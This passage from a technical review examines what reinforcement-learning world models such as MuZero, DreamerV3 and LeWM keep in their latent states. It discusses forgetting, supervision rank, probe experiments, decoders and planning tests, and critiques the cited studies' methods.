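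Nijjer then froze the world model and retrained only the actor on imagined sequences, with no new contact with the environment. Dreamer's usual reinforcement learning did not reliably restore the skill in any of the three runs. Training the actor to imitate the best quarter of the imagined sequences, as scored by the world model's own predictions, worked in all three. The world model therefore still held usable information about the old task, which a test of the agent's behaviour alone would have missed.

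The study is careful, and Nijjer registered its predictions in advance, but it is small. It tests one task order at each sequence length, and the contrast between model and actor rests on a single forgotten task. It also provides little evidence about whether training removes information that the reward doesn't need, because training still required the information that the world model retained. With replay, the loss keeps penalising errors in predicting the old task's rewards, and DreamerV3 also has to reconstruct the old observations.

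The runs without replay address the question more directly. When Nijjer trained agents on two tasks in sequence and discarded the earlier experience, returns on the first task fell from 0.96 to 0.0, 0.27 and 0.12. Freezing the actor after the first task didn't help, with returns of 0.0, 0.0 and 0.07. Nijjer interprets this as a total overwrite of the world model's representation. That may be correct, but a frozen actor would also fail if the model had kept the information and encoded it differently. The encoding changed somewhat even with replay, since the latent vectors for old situations drifted while the reward predictions stayed accurate. Telling loss from re-encoding would require fitting a new probe, or training a new actor, on the model trained without replay.

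## Which training signals put a variable into the latent state

A latent state may also lack a variable because training never put it there. This is probably the bigger risk for a model like MuZero, which has no earlier knowledge to forget. Vakalis (July 2026; an earlier version was titled *The Rank-One Corner*) provides the most direct controlled test of what training adds. In the artificial environments used for the experiments, the experimenter knows every variable the model ought to hold and can count how many of them training put into the latent state.

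### Task closure, reachability, admission and assignment

Counting the missing variables requires a list of the variables the model should have. Vakalis calls this list the task closure, which is the smallest set of variables from which a model can answer a given family of questions about the future, up to a given number of steps ahead. If the only question about the five-cell corridor is how much reward a sequence of actions will earn when the goal is the middle cell, the closure is the cell number. If the questions also include whether the lamp will be lit, the closure contains the lamp as well.

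The closure of a quantity can contain more than the quantity itself. For example, predicting the next position of a weight bouncing on a spring requires its velocity as well as its current position, because the weight passes through the same point going up and coming down. The state abstractions described earlier are defined for the reward, the value or the best action, but the closure can be defined for any quantity, so it can also describe what a new goal would need.

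Vakalis then separates three questions about each variable in the closure:

- Reachability is whether the data behind a training signal are enough to identify the variable.
- Admission is whether the variable is readable from the trained latent state, with a probe score above a set threshold.
- Assignment is which source of information the model relies on for the variable when several could supply it. To find out, a researcher removes one source at a time from a frozen model and checks whether the variable is still readable.

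A variable can reach the latent state by four routes. The first is reconstruction, which can supply an object's colour because it is visible in every frame. The second is what Vakalis calls recurrence, where the model carries information forward in memory, as it must with an instruction that appears only once. The third is filtering, where the model infers something it never sees, such as friction, from how things move. The fourth is explicit supervision, where the model is trained to predict a reward, a value or some other number. A model can't learn a variable that none of these routes can identify, however long it trains, and even a variable that one of them can identify may be missing from the latent state.

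### Supervision rank

A training loss is a single number, but it can add up the errors of many predictions. Supervision rank is the number of independent quantities that the target makes the model predict. Write the closure variables as a list $L$, and suppose that each entry of the target $Y$ is a weighted sum of them, with the weights in a matrix $U$, so that $Y = U^\top L$. Then

$$r_{\text{sup}} = \operatorname{rank}\left(\operatorname{Cov}(Y)\right) = \operatorname{rank}\left(U^\top \Sigma_L U\right)$$

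where $\Sigma_L$ is the covariance matrix of the variables in the training data.

For example, suppose there are two variables, $L_1$ and $L_2$, which vary independently with variance 1. If the model has to predict $L_1 + L_2$ and $2L_1 + 2L_2$, the target has two entries, and its covariance matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 4 \\ 4 & 8 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second row is twice the first, so the rank is 1. A model that knows only the sum of the variables can predict both entries perfectly. If the entries are $L_1 + L_2$ and $L_1 - L_2$ instead, the matrix is

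$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

which has rank 2. The model now needs both variables, since anyone who knows their sum and their difference can work out each of them.

The rank also depends on the data. If $L_1$ and $L_2$ are always equal during training, the target's rank drops from 2 to 1. A model that learned only one of the variables would make no errors in training but would fail once the two differed.

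In a linear model, every output is a weighted sum of latent entries. A standard result is that the best predictor of $d$ independent quantities uses at most $d$ weighted sums, or directions, of the latent state, however many entries the state has. When a linear network starts from small weights, gradient descent learns only those $d$ directions. Vakalis's networks are not linear, so the theory only suggests what they might do.

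### Four variables behind a distractor

In the main experiments, four variables drift slowly, and each controls a blurred spot at its own place in a 64-by-64 image. A much stronger varying pattern, the distractor, affects every pixel. A linear probe on the images still recovers the variables with an $R^2$ of about 0.85, where $R^2$ is the share of a variable's variation that the probe explains. So if the variables are missing from the latent state, the model didn't record them.

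The world model is similar to DreamerV3. It learns to reconstruct the images, and an extra head learns to predict the target from only the random component of the latent state. In a first version, the head could also read the deterministic memory, and it got the variables from there while the random component recorded the distractor. Without a distractor, the random component held the variables well, with an $R^2$ of 0.87 to 0.89, so the architecture can represent them.

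After training, Vakalis froze the model and fitted linear probes to the random component. A variable counted as admitted if its score on held-out data was at least 2.5 standard deviations above the average for models trained only to reconstruct. Vakalis set this threshold after seeing the baseline scores, which would be a concern if the counts were sensitive to it. They aren't, because variables in the target scored about 0.8 and the others about −0.05. (A negative $R^2$ means that the probe did slightly worse than guessing the average every time.)

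In another control, Vakalis shuffled the targets so that they no longer matched the images. The variables' score fell to −0.04, while the distractor was still readable, with a score of 0.395. The extra head therefore helps only when its target carries information about the variables.

When the target was a single value, the probes recovered the four variables with an $R^2$ of 0.10, compared with 0.765 when the target covered all four. The low score is partly inevitable, because if the variables are independent and vary equally, even a perfect record of one combination of them explains only a quarter of their total variation.

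The more informative experiment varied the number of independent targets from one to four, and the model added exactly as many directions to its latent state as there were targets. Vakalis got the same counts by training its value head on one to four different value functions, although recovery was weaker, with a total $R^2$ of 0.11, 0.27, 0.47 and 0.55. These counts are averages over two or three runs. In one run with two targets, a variable outside the target scored 0.026, just above the threshold of about 0.025. Still, the pattern matches what value equivalence predicts for extra rewards.

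Giving more weight to a single target did not put the other variables into the latent state. Vakalis increased the weight by a factor of 4.5, to match the total variance of the four-part target. Although recovery of the one supervised variable rose from 0.84 to 0.92, the other three stayed at the baseline. The control is imperfect, because the gradient from the heavier single target was still less than a quarter as large as the gradient from four targets.

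In a simpler synthetic test with a continuous latent state, the count rose with the size of the latent state but stopped at the number of targets, even when the latent state was several times larger than the closure. This weakens the argument that MuZero might capture the rest of the environment because its latent state has room for it. When the latent state was barely large enough for the closure, raising the weight on the target pushed the distractor out as the variables came in.

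Supervision rank predicts how many directions a model encodes in its latent state, but not how strongly it encodes them. In another test, Vakalis supervised four variables that differed in how predictable they were over time. All four became readable from the latent state, but the second most predictable was the weakest in each of three runs. Vakalis did not identify the cause.

### Variables that need no help from the reward

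In some settings, the training target doesn't affect which variables enter the latent state. Vakalis used a control task in which a single frame determines four variables almost perfectly ($R^2$ of 0.998). One model trained with the values for a single reward, another with the values for a family of rewards, and a third with reconstruction and no reward. All three encoded all four variables, and the agent with one reward earned as much as the agent with many. A scalar reward is enough if reconstruction already records what later goals will need.

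But being visible doesn't guarantee that a variable enters the latent state. The four variables behind the distractor were also visible in every frame, and training on reconstruction left them out. This is the objective mismatch described earlier.

Recurrence can also keep a variable in the latent state without any reward, but only for a while. When a cue appeared briefly and then vanished, models trained only to reconstruct still held it almost perfectly after 5 steps, but after 45 steps it could be recovered only at chance level. In all three runs, the model kept the cue throughout if a training target required it later and the training sequences were long enough to include both the cue and that target.

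Vakalis proposes a still untested rule for how the routes combine. The number of directions admitted to the latent state should equal the number covered by at least one of reconstruction, recurrence, filtering and the explicit target. If reconstruction supplies two of four variables, and a target of rank 2 covers one of these and one new variable, the model should end up with three. By this rule, a second reward helps with later goals only to the extent that it covers something the model doesn't already record.

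### When the incentive is very small

A model may fail to learn a variable even when it could infer that variable from its data and use it to predict better. Vakalis showed this in a separate environment where the model reads seven streams of symbols and predicts what comes next. In one stream, each value depends on the previous one, with a strength that is fixed within an episode but differs between episodes. A model can't infer this strength from a single observation, but it could estimate it by keeping a running statistic.

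Vakalis calculated how much inferring the strength from the history could improve prediction, by comparing the best possible predictor that does this with the best possible one that doesn't know the strength. The difference was about 0.3% of the total prediction loss. In models trained only to predict the next symbol, the strength could not be read from any part of the state that Vakalis tested. When Vakalis added a head that had to predict the strength, and kept the architecture, data and number of training steps the same, a probe could read the strength on new data. So the network could learn the strength from these data, but next-symbol prediction provided too weak a training signal. Vakalis describes this analysis as exploratory, and it covers only one environment.

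In the corridor with small random rewards, exact Q-values reveal the lamp, but ignoring it reduces accuracy very little. Vakalis's result suggests that a trained encoder might never record the lamp.

The reduction in loss does not predict where a model gets its information. Vakalis built a variable that the model could learn either from a single frame or, with more difficulty, from changes over time. Vakalis measured how much the training loss rose without each source, and predicted that the model would rely on the source whose removal raised the loss more. The model relied on the frame even when removing the temporal source raised the loss much more. A model trained without reconstruction learned the variable from the temporal source with an $R^2$ of 0.90, so that source was not too hard to use. The same pattern appeared in a recurrent model trained on sequences recorded from a transformer,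 the architecture behind most language models.

Near the point where the temporal source first made the variable readable, the variable entered the latent state in some runs but not in others, even with the same data and architecture. A single trained model is therefore weak evidence about what a training method retains in borderline cases. The source can also matter for a new goal, because a variable that the model takes from the current frame may disappear from the latent state when the object goes out of view.

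### From linear targets to real rewards

These results come from one author's experiments in synthetic environments, with a few runs per condition. In one version with a continuous latent state, the variables were readable on the training data but not in new episodes, although the new images still contained them. Vakalis found no explanation for this.

A more important limit on what these experiments show about MuZero is that the models in the main experiments also reconstruct their observations, so they aren't trained on reward alone. Removing reconstruction could change the result in either direction. The model would have no training signal to record the distractor, which would leave more space in the latent state, but it would also have no signal to record the variables outside the target.

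The one-for-one count also applies only to targets that are weighted sums of the variables, all predicted for the same moment. MuZero predicts rewards at several future steps, which can raise the supervision rank even if the reward itself is simple. Suppose an object has position $x$ and velocity $v$, which vary independently with variance 1, and the reward equals the position. The reward now is $x$, and one step later it is $x + v$. The covariance matrix of these two targets is

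$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

which has rank 2, so one reward function makes the model learn both variables.

A nonlinear reward may also supply more than one direction. The gradient of a reward lists how much the reward changes when each variable changes slightly. For the reward $L_1 + L_2$, the gradient is $(1, 1)$ in every state, so training only ever teaches the model about that one combination. For the reward $L_1 L_2$, the gradient is $(L_2, L_1)$, which points in different directions in different states. One can count the directions by averaging the products of the gradient's entries over the training data:

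$$G = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla r \, \nabla r^\top\right]$$

If the variables are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, $G$ is the identity matrix for the reward $L_1 L_2$, so its rank is 2. For the reward $L_1 + L_2$, every entry of $G$ is 1, so its rank is 1.

However, a rank of 2 does not force the model to store both variables. If it only has to predict the current reward, it can store the product $L_1 L_2$ as one number, and a linear probe can recover neither variable from that. The model needs both variables to predict the reward after each action when the dynamics let actions change each one separately. If one action raises $L_1$ by 1, the next reward is $L_1 L_2 + L_2$, and if another raises $L_2$ by 1, it is $L_1 L_2 + L_1$.

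Vakalis warns that for nonlinear rewards, this count depends on how one describes the state. If the product is itself one of the coordinates, the same reward has rank 1. The count can also miss variables that matter. A reward of 1 inside a target area and 0 outside has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, but a model can't predict it without information about the position. Vakalis's experiments therefore don't show that an agent with one reward learns only one variable. These caveats don't apply to a variable like the lamp in the original corridor, which affects no reward.

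### Supervised variables in a model without reconstruction

In *Supervise What Decides Success*, Hara and Suzuki (2026) provide independent evidence about adding targets in robotics. They worked with LeWM, a world model that predicts its own latent state and has no decoder. A planner uses LeWM to choose actions that bring the predicted latent state close to the latent state of a goal image. In a task where a robot stacks cubes, success requires the hand to be within 2 cm of its goal position, but a linear probe could locate the hand only to within 3.2 cm. They added a linear head to predict the hand's position during training and removed it afterwards. The probe's error fell to 0.14 cm.

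In another test, a model used a pretrained image encoder and received the hand's position as an input, but the position still could not be read to within 2 cm. Supervising the position raised the success rate, which fits the distinction between the information in a model's data and the information that training makes it record.

The effect on planning depended on which positions were supervised. The table shows the percentage-point change in LeWM's success rate across 2,000 stacking trials.

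| Added target | Trials that only require moving the hand | Trials that require carrying a cube |
|---|---|---|
| hand position | +5.9 | −8.2 |
| cube position | −7.9 | +6.8 |
| both | +9.1 | +1.2 (not significant) |

The model supervised on the cube's position did worse at moving the hand, even though a probe could read the hand's position from its predicted states more accurately than before. The extra information didn't help the planner, which compares whole latent states and has no separate access to the hand. In Vakalis's results, by contrast, variables outside the target stayed unreadable. The hand's position may have become easier to read because the hand and the cube move together whenever the robot carries the cube, so learning about one helps with the other. Hara and Suzuki trained only one model per condition. Five stacking models supervised on both positions, with different weights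 and seeds, improved overall success by between 1.4 and 11.4 points.

Whether a probe can find a variable also depends on which part of the latent state it reads. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, looked for a task variable in six parts of DreamerV3's state at four points in training. Only the scores from which the model computes the probabilities of its random component passed the test every time. The deterministic memory and the sampled values, which the model uses in imagined rollouts, never passed. Even 1,024 samples were not enough to recover the information in the probabilities.

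The same work shows that a probe can read a variable from the latent state even when the model predicts changes in that variable badly. In three LeWM models of a simulated running robot, a probe could read the robot's speed from encoded observations with an $R^2$ of about 0.6. Vakalis then changed the robot's actions and compared the real effect on speed after five steps with each model's prediction. All three predictions were worse than assuming no effect. The latent state as a whole changed in roughly the right direction, but the part of the change that encoded speed was 1.7 to 2.6 times too large and almost unrelated to the real effect. Five models of another design, PreJEPA, did not fail this badly, but they tended to predict too small an effect, and a probe on their predicted states was less accurate than one on the real outcomes.

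## What probes find inside trained models

Other researchers have studied models trained on ordinary games and control tasks rather than artificial environments like Vakalis's. Few of these models learned from reward alone, and in those that did, the researchers mostly looked for variables that affect the reward. Their experiments therefore show more about how well such models represent these variables than about whether they retain other information.

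### How a probe experiment works

In a probe experiment, the researcher runs an agent in a simulator and records the frozen model's latent state at every step, along with the true value of some variable. The researcher then trains the probe on part of this recording to predict the variable from the latent state, and scores its predictions on the rest. The usual score is again $R^2$, which is negative when the probe does worse than always guessing the variable's average.

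A probe may need more than one latent state. It can't read an object's speed from a single still picture, but it can compare the object's positions across several. When LeWM's input is images, *Understanding the limits of latent world models* gives its nonlinear probe three consecutive latent vectors.

The controls matter as much as the probe. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) examined two models that learn to predict the next image of an Atari game. IRIS converts each image into 16 discrete tokens and predicts the next tokens with a transformer. DIAMOND produces the next image by diffusion, starting from noise and removing it in steps. Zhang took 10,000 frames of Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and read the true positions from the console's memory. The table gives the probe's $R^2$ at the best layer of each model.

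| What the probe reads | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| untrained model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |
| raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
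| DIAMOND, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Shuffling the labels pairs each latent state with the value from some other frame, so a probe could still score well only by exploiting a flaw in the test. Probing the untrained model shows how much information a network passes on before training, and probing the raw pixels shows what a probe can read directly from the input. For the paddle and the score, the pixels do as well as either model, so the last two columns give no evidence about what the models learned. The ball's position is more informative because probes can read it only from the trained models.

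A probe can score below zero because it overfits, even when its input contains the information. A least-squares probe with 2,000 inputs, fitted to 6,000 examples whose inputs are unrelated to the target, will score about −0.5 on new data because it has fitted the noise. Zhang's probes score about the same on shuffled labels, so they probably had many inputs relative to the number of frames. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, and each probe learned from 8,000 frames. On a plain background, a weighted sum of pixels can locate a ball exactly if each pixel's weight is its column number, but the probe fitted to the images scored −1.31.

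A failed probe does not prove that information is absent, because the probe may have had too few examples or the wrong form. In one of DIAMOND's later layers, a linear probe for the ball's horizontal position scored −0.27 and a nonlinear one scored 0.91. A probe may also read the wrong part of the model, as Vakalis found with the six parts of DreamerV3's state. A more flexible probe is less likely to miss information, but it can also work out things that the model has not. A large enough network could find the ball in the raw pixels, so finding it in a model's internal state would not by itself show that the model had learned to track it.

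Even when a probe succeeds, the model might never use the information the probe found. Researchers test this by intervening on the model's internal state. Zhang shifted IRIS's state along the direction that the ball probe had found, by larger and larger amounts, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The size of the shift and the size of the change had a correlation of 0.97, and Zhang concludes that the model uses the representation. That conclusion seems too strong to me, because a bigger shift in almost any direction should change the predictions more, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. A more convincing test would shift the state by the equivalent of one column and check whether the next predicted image shows the ball one column over.

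IRIS and DIAMOND are still a useful comparison for reward-only models because they are trained directly to predict the next image. Even so, probes recover the ball's vertical position in Breakout only moderately well, with an $R^2$ of about 0.6. A similar score in a reward-only model would therefore not show that training on reward had discarded the ball's position. In Pong, which has fewer objects on screen, linear probes for the ball scored 0.97 and 0.98.

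### What plain MuZero represents

De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) took the earliest close look at MuZero's latent states in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, using plots rather than probes. They trained small agents, with latent states of only four or eight entries, on MountainCar, the hill-climbing task from the extraction experiments. They then encoded every combination of position and speed and plotted the resulting latent vectors in three dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most.

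The drawings show the car's two-dimensional state space as a curved sheet, stretched in some places and compressed in others. Agents trained on reward alone, with no added loss, recovered most of this space. The task also affected the sheet's shape. The encoder placed some states far apart despite their nearly identical positions and speeds, because they have very different values when the car needs a long detour to get from one to the other.

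This is good evidence that reward training can teach a model about position and speed, but both variables affect how soon the car reaches the top. The environment contained nothing irrelevant to reward, such as a lamp, that the model could have retained or discarded. The latent vector also had little room for such information. It has four entries, but MuZero rescales it so that the smallest is 0 and the largest is 1, which leaves two free entries, and the car's state already has two variables.

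De Vries and colleagues also compared two latent states for the same moment, one encoded from the real observation and one produced by encoding an earlier observation and rolling the dynamics forward. Across experiments, the two methods repeatedly produced paths through different regions of the latent space. MuZero's loss doesn't require the two states to match, so long as both give the right rewards, values and policies. A probe fitted to encoded states may therefore fail on rolled-forward ones, even if they contain the same information in another form.

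The agents could still use the model despite the mismatch. In another test, they saw the real state only once every few steps and relied on their own predictions in between. All of them still solved MountainCar with one observation every ten steps, although training had unrolled the model for only three. One agent, trained with an extra loss that pulled imagined states toward encoded ones, managed 200 steps without an observation, though that result comes from a single run.

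Haile (2026), in *SkyNet*, fit linear probes to an ordinary MuZero agent that played the card game Skyjo. Each player has a grid of 12 cards, most of them face down at first, and the lowest total wins. Using 44,179 decisions from 150 games, the probes predicted the number of face-down cards with an $R^2$ of 0.75 and the sum of the visible cards with an $R^2$ of 0.48, but the $R^2$ for the sum of the face-down cards was below zero. Haile also trained a modified agent with heads that predict the winner and the final ranking. Probes on its latent state had an $R^2$ of 0.08 for the player's own face-down cards and 0.17 for the opponent's. Haile concludes that ordinary MuZero entirely discards information about the face-down cards' total.

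The probes don't support that conclusion. The agent never sees the hidden cards, so it has no exact total to discard and can only estimate one. A rough estimate is five times the number of face-down cards, because the average card in the deck is worth about 5. If both measurements concern the same player's cards, a probe that can read that number should predict the total better than a constant guess. The negative score suggests a problem with the probe, such as overfitting to the 150 games.

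The modified agent's positive scores are puzzling for a similar reason. They appeared only after the program had added player-identity vectors to the latent state. Those vectors contain nothing about the cards, so any card information the probe read afterwards must already have been in the latent state, even though the same kind of probe had failed to read it there. The earlier probe may have lacked information about whose cards to add up.

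### Decoding MuZero's imagined positions

A decoder can show more than a probe for a single variable, because it turns the latent state back into a picture. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained MuZero agents with decoders on two board games, 9x9 Go and Gomoku (five in a row), and on the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. They did not fit the decoder to a finished model. They trained it together with MuZero, with the combined loss

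$$L = L_{\text{MuZero}} + \lambda_d L_{\text{decoder}} + \lambda_c L_{\text{consistency}}$$

The decoder loss is a reconstruction loss, applied both to freshly encoded states and to the states after each of up to five imagined steps. The consistency loss is a self-prediction loss. In the board games, $\lambda_d$ was 1 and $\lambda_c$ was 0. In Atari, where images are harder to reproduce, $\lambda_d$ was 25 and $\lambda_c$ was 1.

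With no imagined steps, the decoded boards were accurate for positions from recent play, and the decoded Atari screens had roughly the right outlines, but the ghosts in Ms. Pacman were blurry and the ball in Breakout was missing. When Guei and colleagues gave the finished models positions from the start of training, when play was much weaker, the pictures got worse in every game. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2024) studies a related problem, MuZero's value predictions in unfamiliar situations.

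The ball's absence from the decoded Breakout images also doesn't show that the model lost track of it. The agent averaged about 359 points, which would be very hard without some information about where the ball is. The ball covers only a few of the 9,216 pixels in the picture, so a decoder that leaves it out makes a very small error.

Guei and colleagues then decoded states after 1, 5, 10 and 20 imagined steps. In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards were clear for the first few steps but blurred by step 20. In Atari, errors appeared sooner and affected small or moving objects most. Long rollouts in the board games still followed the course of the real game, whereas in Atari only the five-step rollouts did. Training unrolls the model for only five steps, so neither the decoder nor the dynamics was trained on longer rollouts.

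They attribute the difference to visual complexity, which is plausible, but board games differ from Atari in other relevant ways. In Go, almost any stone can affect who wins, so predicting the winner already requires knowing most of the board. The next position also follows exactly from the current one and the move. Much of an Atari screen has no effect on later rewards.

One such item is the score printed on the screen, which is the closest match in these games to the corridor's lamp. In MuZero, the score tended to blur after unrolling in all three Atari games, even though the decoder loss penalised this. In IRIS, a probe could read the score almost perfectly. MuZero may lose the score because no future reward depends on the digits, or because the digits are small and detailed, since small details blurred whether they mattered or not. In Breakout, the bricks still standing also carry much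 of the same information as the score.

### How search copes with inaccurate states

MuZero plays well even though its imagined states become inaccurate, and Guei and colleagues examined its search to find out why. They decoded the latent state at every node in one Gomoku search tree. The decoded boards were clear at nodes the agent could reach by legal moves, but blurry at nodes past the end of the game or after an impossible move, such as a stone on an occupied point. The predicted values degraded less than the boards. When the researchers continued unrolling after a game had ended, the value still matched the result for about ten more steps.

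The main protection against wrong value estimates is the averaging in the search's backup stage, which lets overestimates and underestimates cancel. If the true value is 0.5 and four imagined states give 0.7, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3, every estimate is wrong but their mean is right. In Go, the error of the mean over 15 or 30 imagined steps was much lower than the error of a single prediction. In Gomoku, the averaged error levelled off at about 0.2. Averaging made no difference in Pong, where the errors were mostly in the same direction but stayed within a narrow range.

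Guei and colleagues support this with a short theoretical argument. Suppose each value in the search equals the true value $\mu$ plus an error. After many visits, the average for an action is $\mu + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the mean error. A standard theorem guarantees that this kind of search finds the best action in the limit when the averages are correct, and it still applies if $\Delta$ shrinks to zero. They assume that $\Delta$ does shrink, based on the experiments in Go and Gomoku, so the argument explains how averaging could work but doesn't prove that it will.

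Measuring playing strength with larger searches is a more direct test. The Go and Gomoku agents kept improving as the number of simulations grew, while the Pong agent stayed at the same level because it already played almost perfectly. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulations, apparently because errors deep in the search tree outweighed the benefit of looking further ahead.

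Averaging corrects noise in the values for the reward that MuZero trained on, but it can't replace a variable that the latent state lacks.

### Whether the added losses changed the model

All of these pictures come from models that were trained to produce them. During training, the decoder's errors pass back through the dynamics and the encoder, which pushes the latent state to contain the picture. Plain MuZero is trained without this pressure.

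Guei and colleagues checked whether the decoder affected playing strength by training a second model for each game without it.

| Game | With decoder | Without decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Go (Elo rating) | 1089 | 1000 |
| Gomoku (Elo rating) | 1049 | 1000 |
| Breakout (points) | 359 | 383 |
| Ms. Pacman (points) | 4,529 | 3,733 |
| Pong (points) | 19.7 | 20.1 |

The differences go in both directions, and Guei and colleagues conclude that the decoder has no significant effect on play overall. Hamrick and colleagues had found much the same, but similar play doesn't imply similar latent states.

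The paper's ablation suggests that the latent states did change, at least in Breakout. With $\lambda_d$ at 15 or below, the decoded pictures were mostly wrong, and at 25 or above they were much better. Turning on the consistency loss also made them much clearer. That loss does not act on the decoder, so it must have helped by changing the latent states that the decoder uses. Playing strength showed no clear trend across these settings.

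In Go, by contrast, the decoded boards were clear even with $\lambda_d$ at 0.1, apart from a few misplaced stones around a ko, a position in which the rules forbid an immediate recapture. The Go model may have represented the board even without the decoder, which would then only have learned to read it. Fitting a decoder to a frozen MuZero model that was trained without one would test this. Guei and colleagues trained such models to compare playing strength, but did not decode them.

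De Vries and colleagues' plain agents avoid this problem, but their environment has only two variables. The MuZero studies therefore leave the question about new goals open. None of them tests a plain MuZero agent for a visible variable that the reward doesn't depend on and compares the result with that from an untrained network.

### Fouling and wear in a simulated engine

*Reward, or the Observation Stream?* (2026) comes closer to such a test, although its agent is not MuZero. It uses TurboSens, a simulator of a turbofan jet engine whose condition has two parts, slowly accumulating wear and fouling. Fouling is dust and other deposits on the engine's components. It masks the wear in the sensor readings, and the agent's maintenance actions clear it from time to time. The agent sees only noisy sensor data, but the researchers know the true state and can probe for both parts.

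The study compared an encoder trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization) to one trained as a JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture). PPO is a widely used method that adjusts a policy directly to earn more reward and does not learn to predict future observations. JEPA is a form of self-prediction and uses no reward. The PPO encoder tracked the fouling, because the policy has to react to it, but lost the underlying wear. The JEPA encoder recovered the wear better but was insensitive to the fouling.

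The theory of abstraction suggests that reward training would produce this pattern. An operator who later wanted to decide when to replace worn parts would get little help from the PPO encoder. The JEPA encoder's insensitivity to fouling shows that self-prediction can also leave information out.

The researchers then combined the two in sequence by pretraining the encoder as a JEPA, freezing it, and training a policy on top of it with PPO. The resulting agent matched the reward of one trained end to end with PPO and recovered the wear better. Its encoder could also be reused for other tasks. Training with both objectives at once did not combine them as cleanly.

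The policy on top of the frozen encoder earned as much reward as before, which is odd because the policy has to react to fouling and the encoder was supposed to be insensitive to it. Perhaps the encoder kept enough information about fouling for a policy network to use, but in a form or at a strength that the probe did not detect.

*From Offline Trajectories to Online Adaptation* (2026), a parallel study of the video game Pokémon Red, found that training a policy damaged the encoder when it wasn't frozen. The encoder, also a JEPA, takes in both the screen and the console's memory, and learns from recorded play. PPO then trains a policy, either with the encoder frozen or while continuing to adjust it. When PPO adjusted the encoder, the squared error of linear probes predicting progress through the game's events rose by a factor of 3.7, and probes for the map and the health of the player's team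 performed 5% to 68% worse.

This is direct evidence of removal, because it compares the same encoder before and after training on reward. However, the agent needed some of what was lost. Progress through the game should matter to almost any reward for playing it, and on 48 starting positions that the agents had never seen, agents with the frozen encoder earned two to eight times as much reward as the alternatives, including those with the adjusted encoder. This looks more like overwriting than selective removal of irrelevant detail.

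### Othello networks and the amount of data

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) is probably the source of the remark that started the LessWrong exchange, about the stronger Othello player having the worse world model. The paper trained one Othello-GPT network on championship games and another on synthetic games made of random legal moves. The network trained on synthetic games predicted an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the one trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network.

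Both networks learned to predict the next move in recorded games, and neither received a reward for winning. The comparison is therefore about the training data and can't show how a reward affects a representation. The two datasets also differed in size as well as quality of play, because a program can generate unlimited random games, while the number of recorded championship games is limited.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) provides a partial check by training networks on game collections of different sizes. With championship games, the illegal-move rate of GPT-2, an early language model design, fell from 49.8% to 17.7% and then 5.6% as the collection grew. With randomly generated games, it fell from 49.2% through 26.8%, 13.6% and 10.4% to below 0.1%. With less data, a network trained on random games did worse than the championship network. The amount of data may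 therefore explain all of the original gap between the two kinds of network, so that gap doesn't show that expert play teaches a network less about the rules.

The kind of data could still matter. Experts avoid most legal moves, so a network that imitates them gets less practice at telling bad moves from illegal ones. In the Pokémon experiments, the diversity of the recorded play mattered more than its expertise. One could test whether the kind of data matters in Othello by training one network on expert games and another on the same number of random games, then probing both for the board state, since illegal-move rates measure only behaviour.

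### Equal probe scores, unequal planning

Even a good probe score is a poor predictor of whether a planner will succeed. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compares five versions of LeWM on PushT, a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. Three versions add action-related training objectives, and one leaves out SIGReg, the term that prevents the latent state from collapsing. The paper tests how well linear probes recover the physical state from one latent vector, the action from two consecutive vectors, and the action from the current and goal vectors.

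| Model | Planning success | State $R^2$ | Action $R^2$ | Action toward goal $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM without SIGReg | 2.0% | −6.14 | 0.14 | −0.67 |
| LeWM | 49.3% | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| LeWM, inverse objective only | 64.0% | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| LeWM, all added heads | 71.3% | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| DA-LeWM | 92.7% | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

Probe scores clearly distinguish the collapsed model from the other four, but they hardly differ among those four, whose planning success ranges from 49% to 93%. Probes recover the physical state equally well from LeWM and DA-LeWM, yet planning succeeds almost twice as often with DA-LeWM.

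*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that the same probe cannot evaluate a latent state meant for prediction and one meant for control, because they compress different information. It cites MuZero to demonstrate that a model can succeed at control while discarding the details of observations. MuZero's success shows that its training needs no loss on those details, but the trained model may still retain them. Probing for the variable that a new reward depends on is still a sensible first test before trying a planner.

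## Planning with other policies and search methods

Since models with equal probe scores can differ so much in planning, a more direct test is to use a trained model in a new way and see whether it still works. The mildest version keeps the reward the same and makes one of three changes:

- Evaluating another policy, which means predicting the rewards of actions that the agent would not normally choose.
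- Searching without the policy prior, so that the search treats all actions as equally promising.
- Replacing the search algorithm.

A model that fails these tests is unlikely to support a new goal, because a new goal usually requires new actions. Passing them is weaker evidence that the model will support one, since the tests still use the reward it was trained on.

The corridor model described earlier, which wrongly predicts that "toggle" in cell 1 leads to cell 2, could fail all three. It overestimates the value of any policy that begins with "toggle", and a search that ignores the agent's habits will rate "toggle" as highly as "right".

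### Predicting rewards for unfamiliar actions

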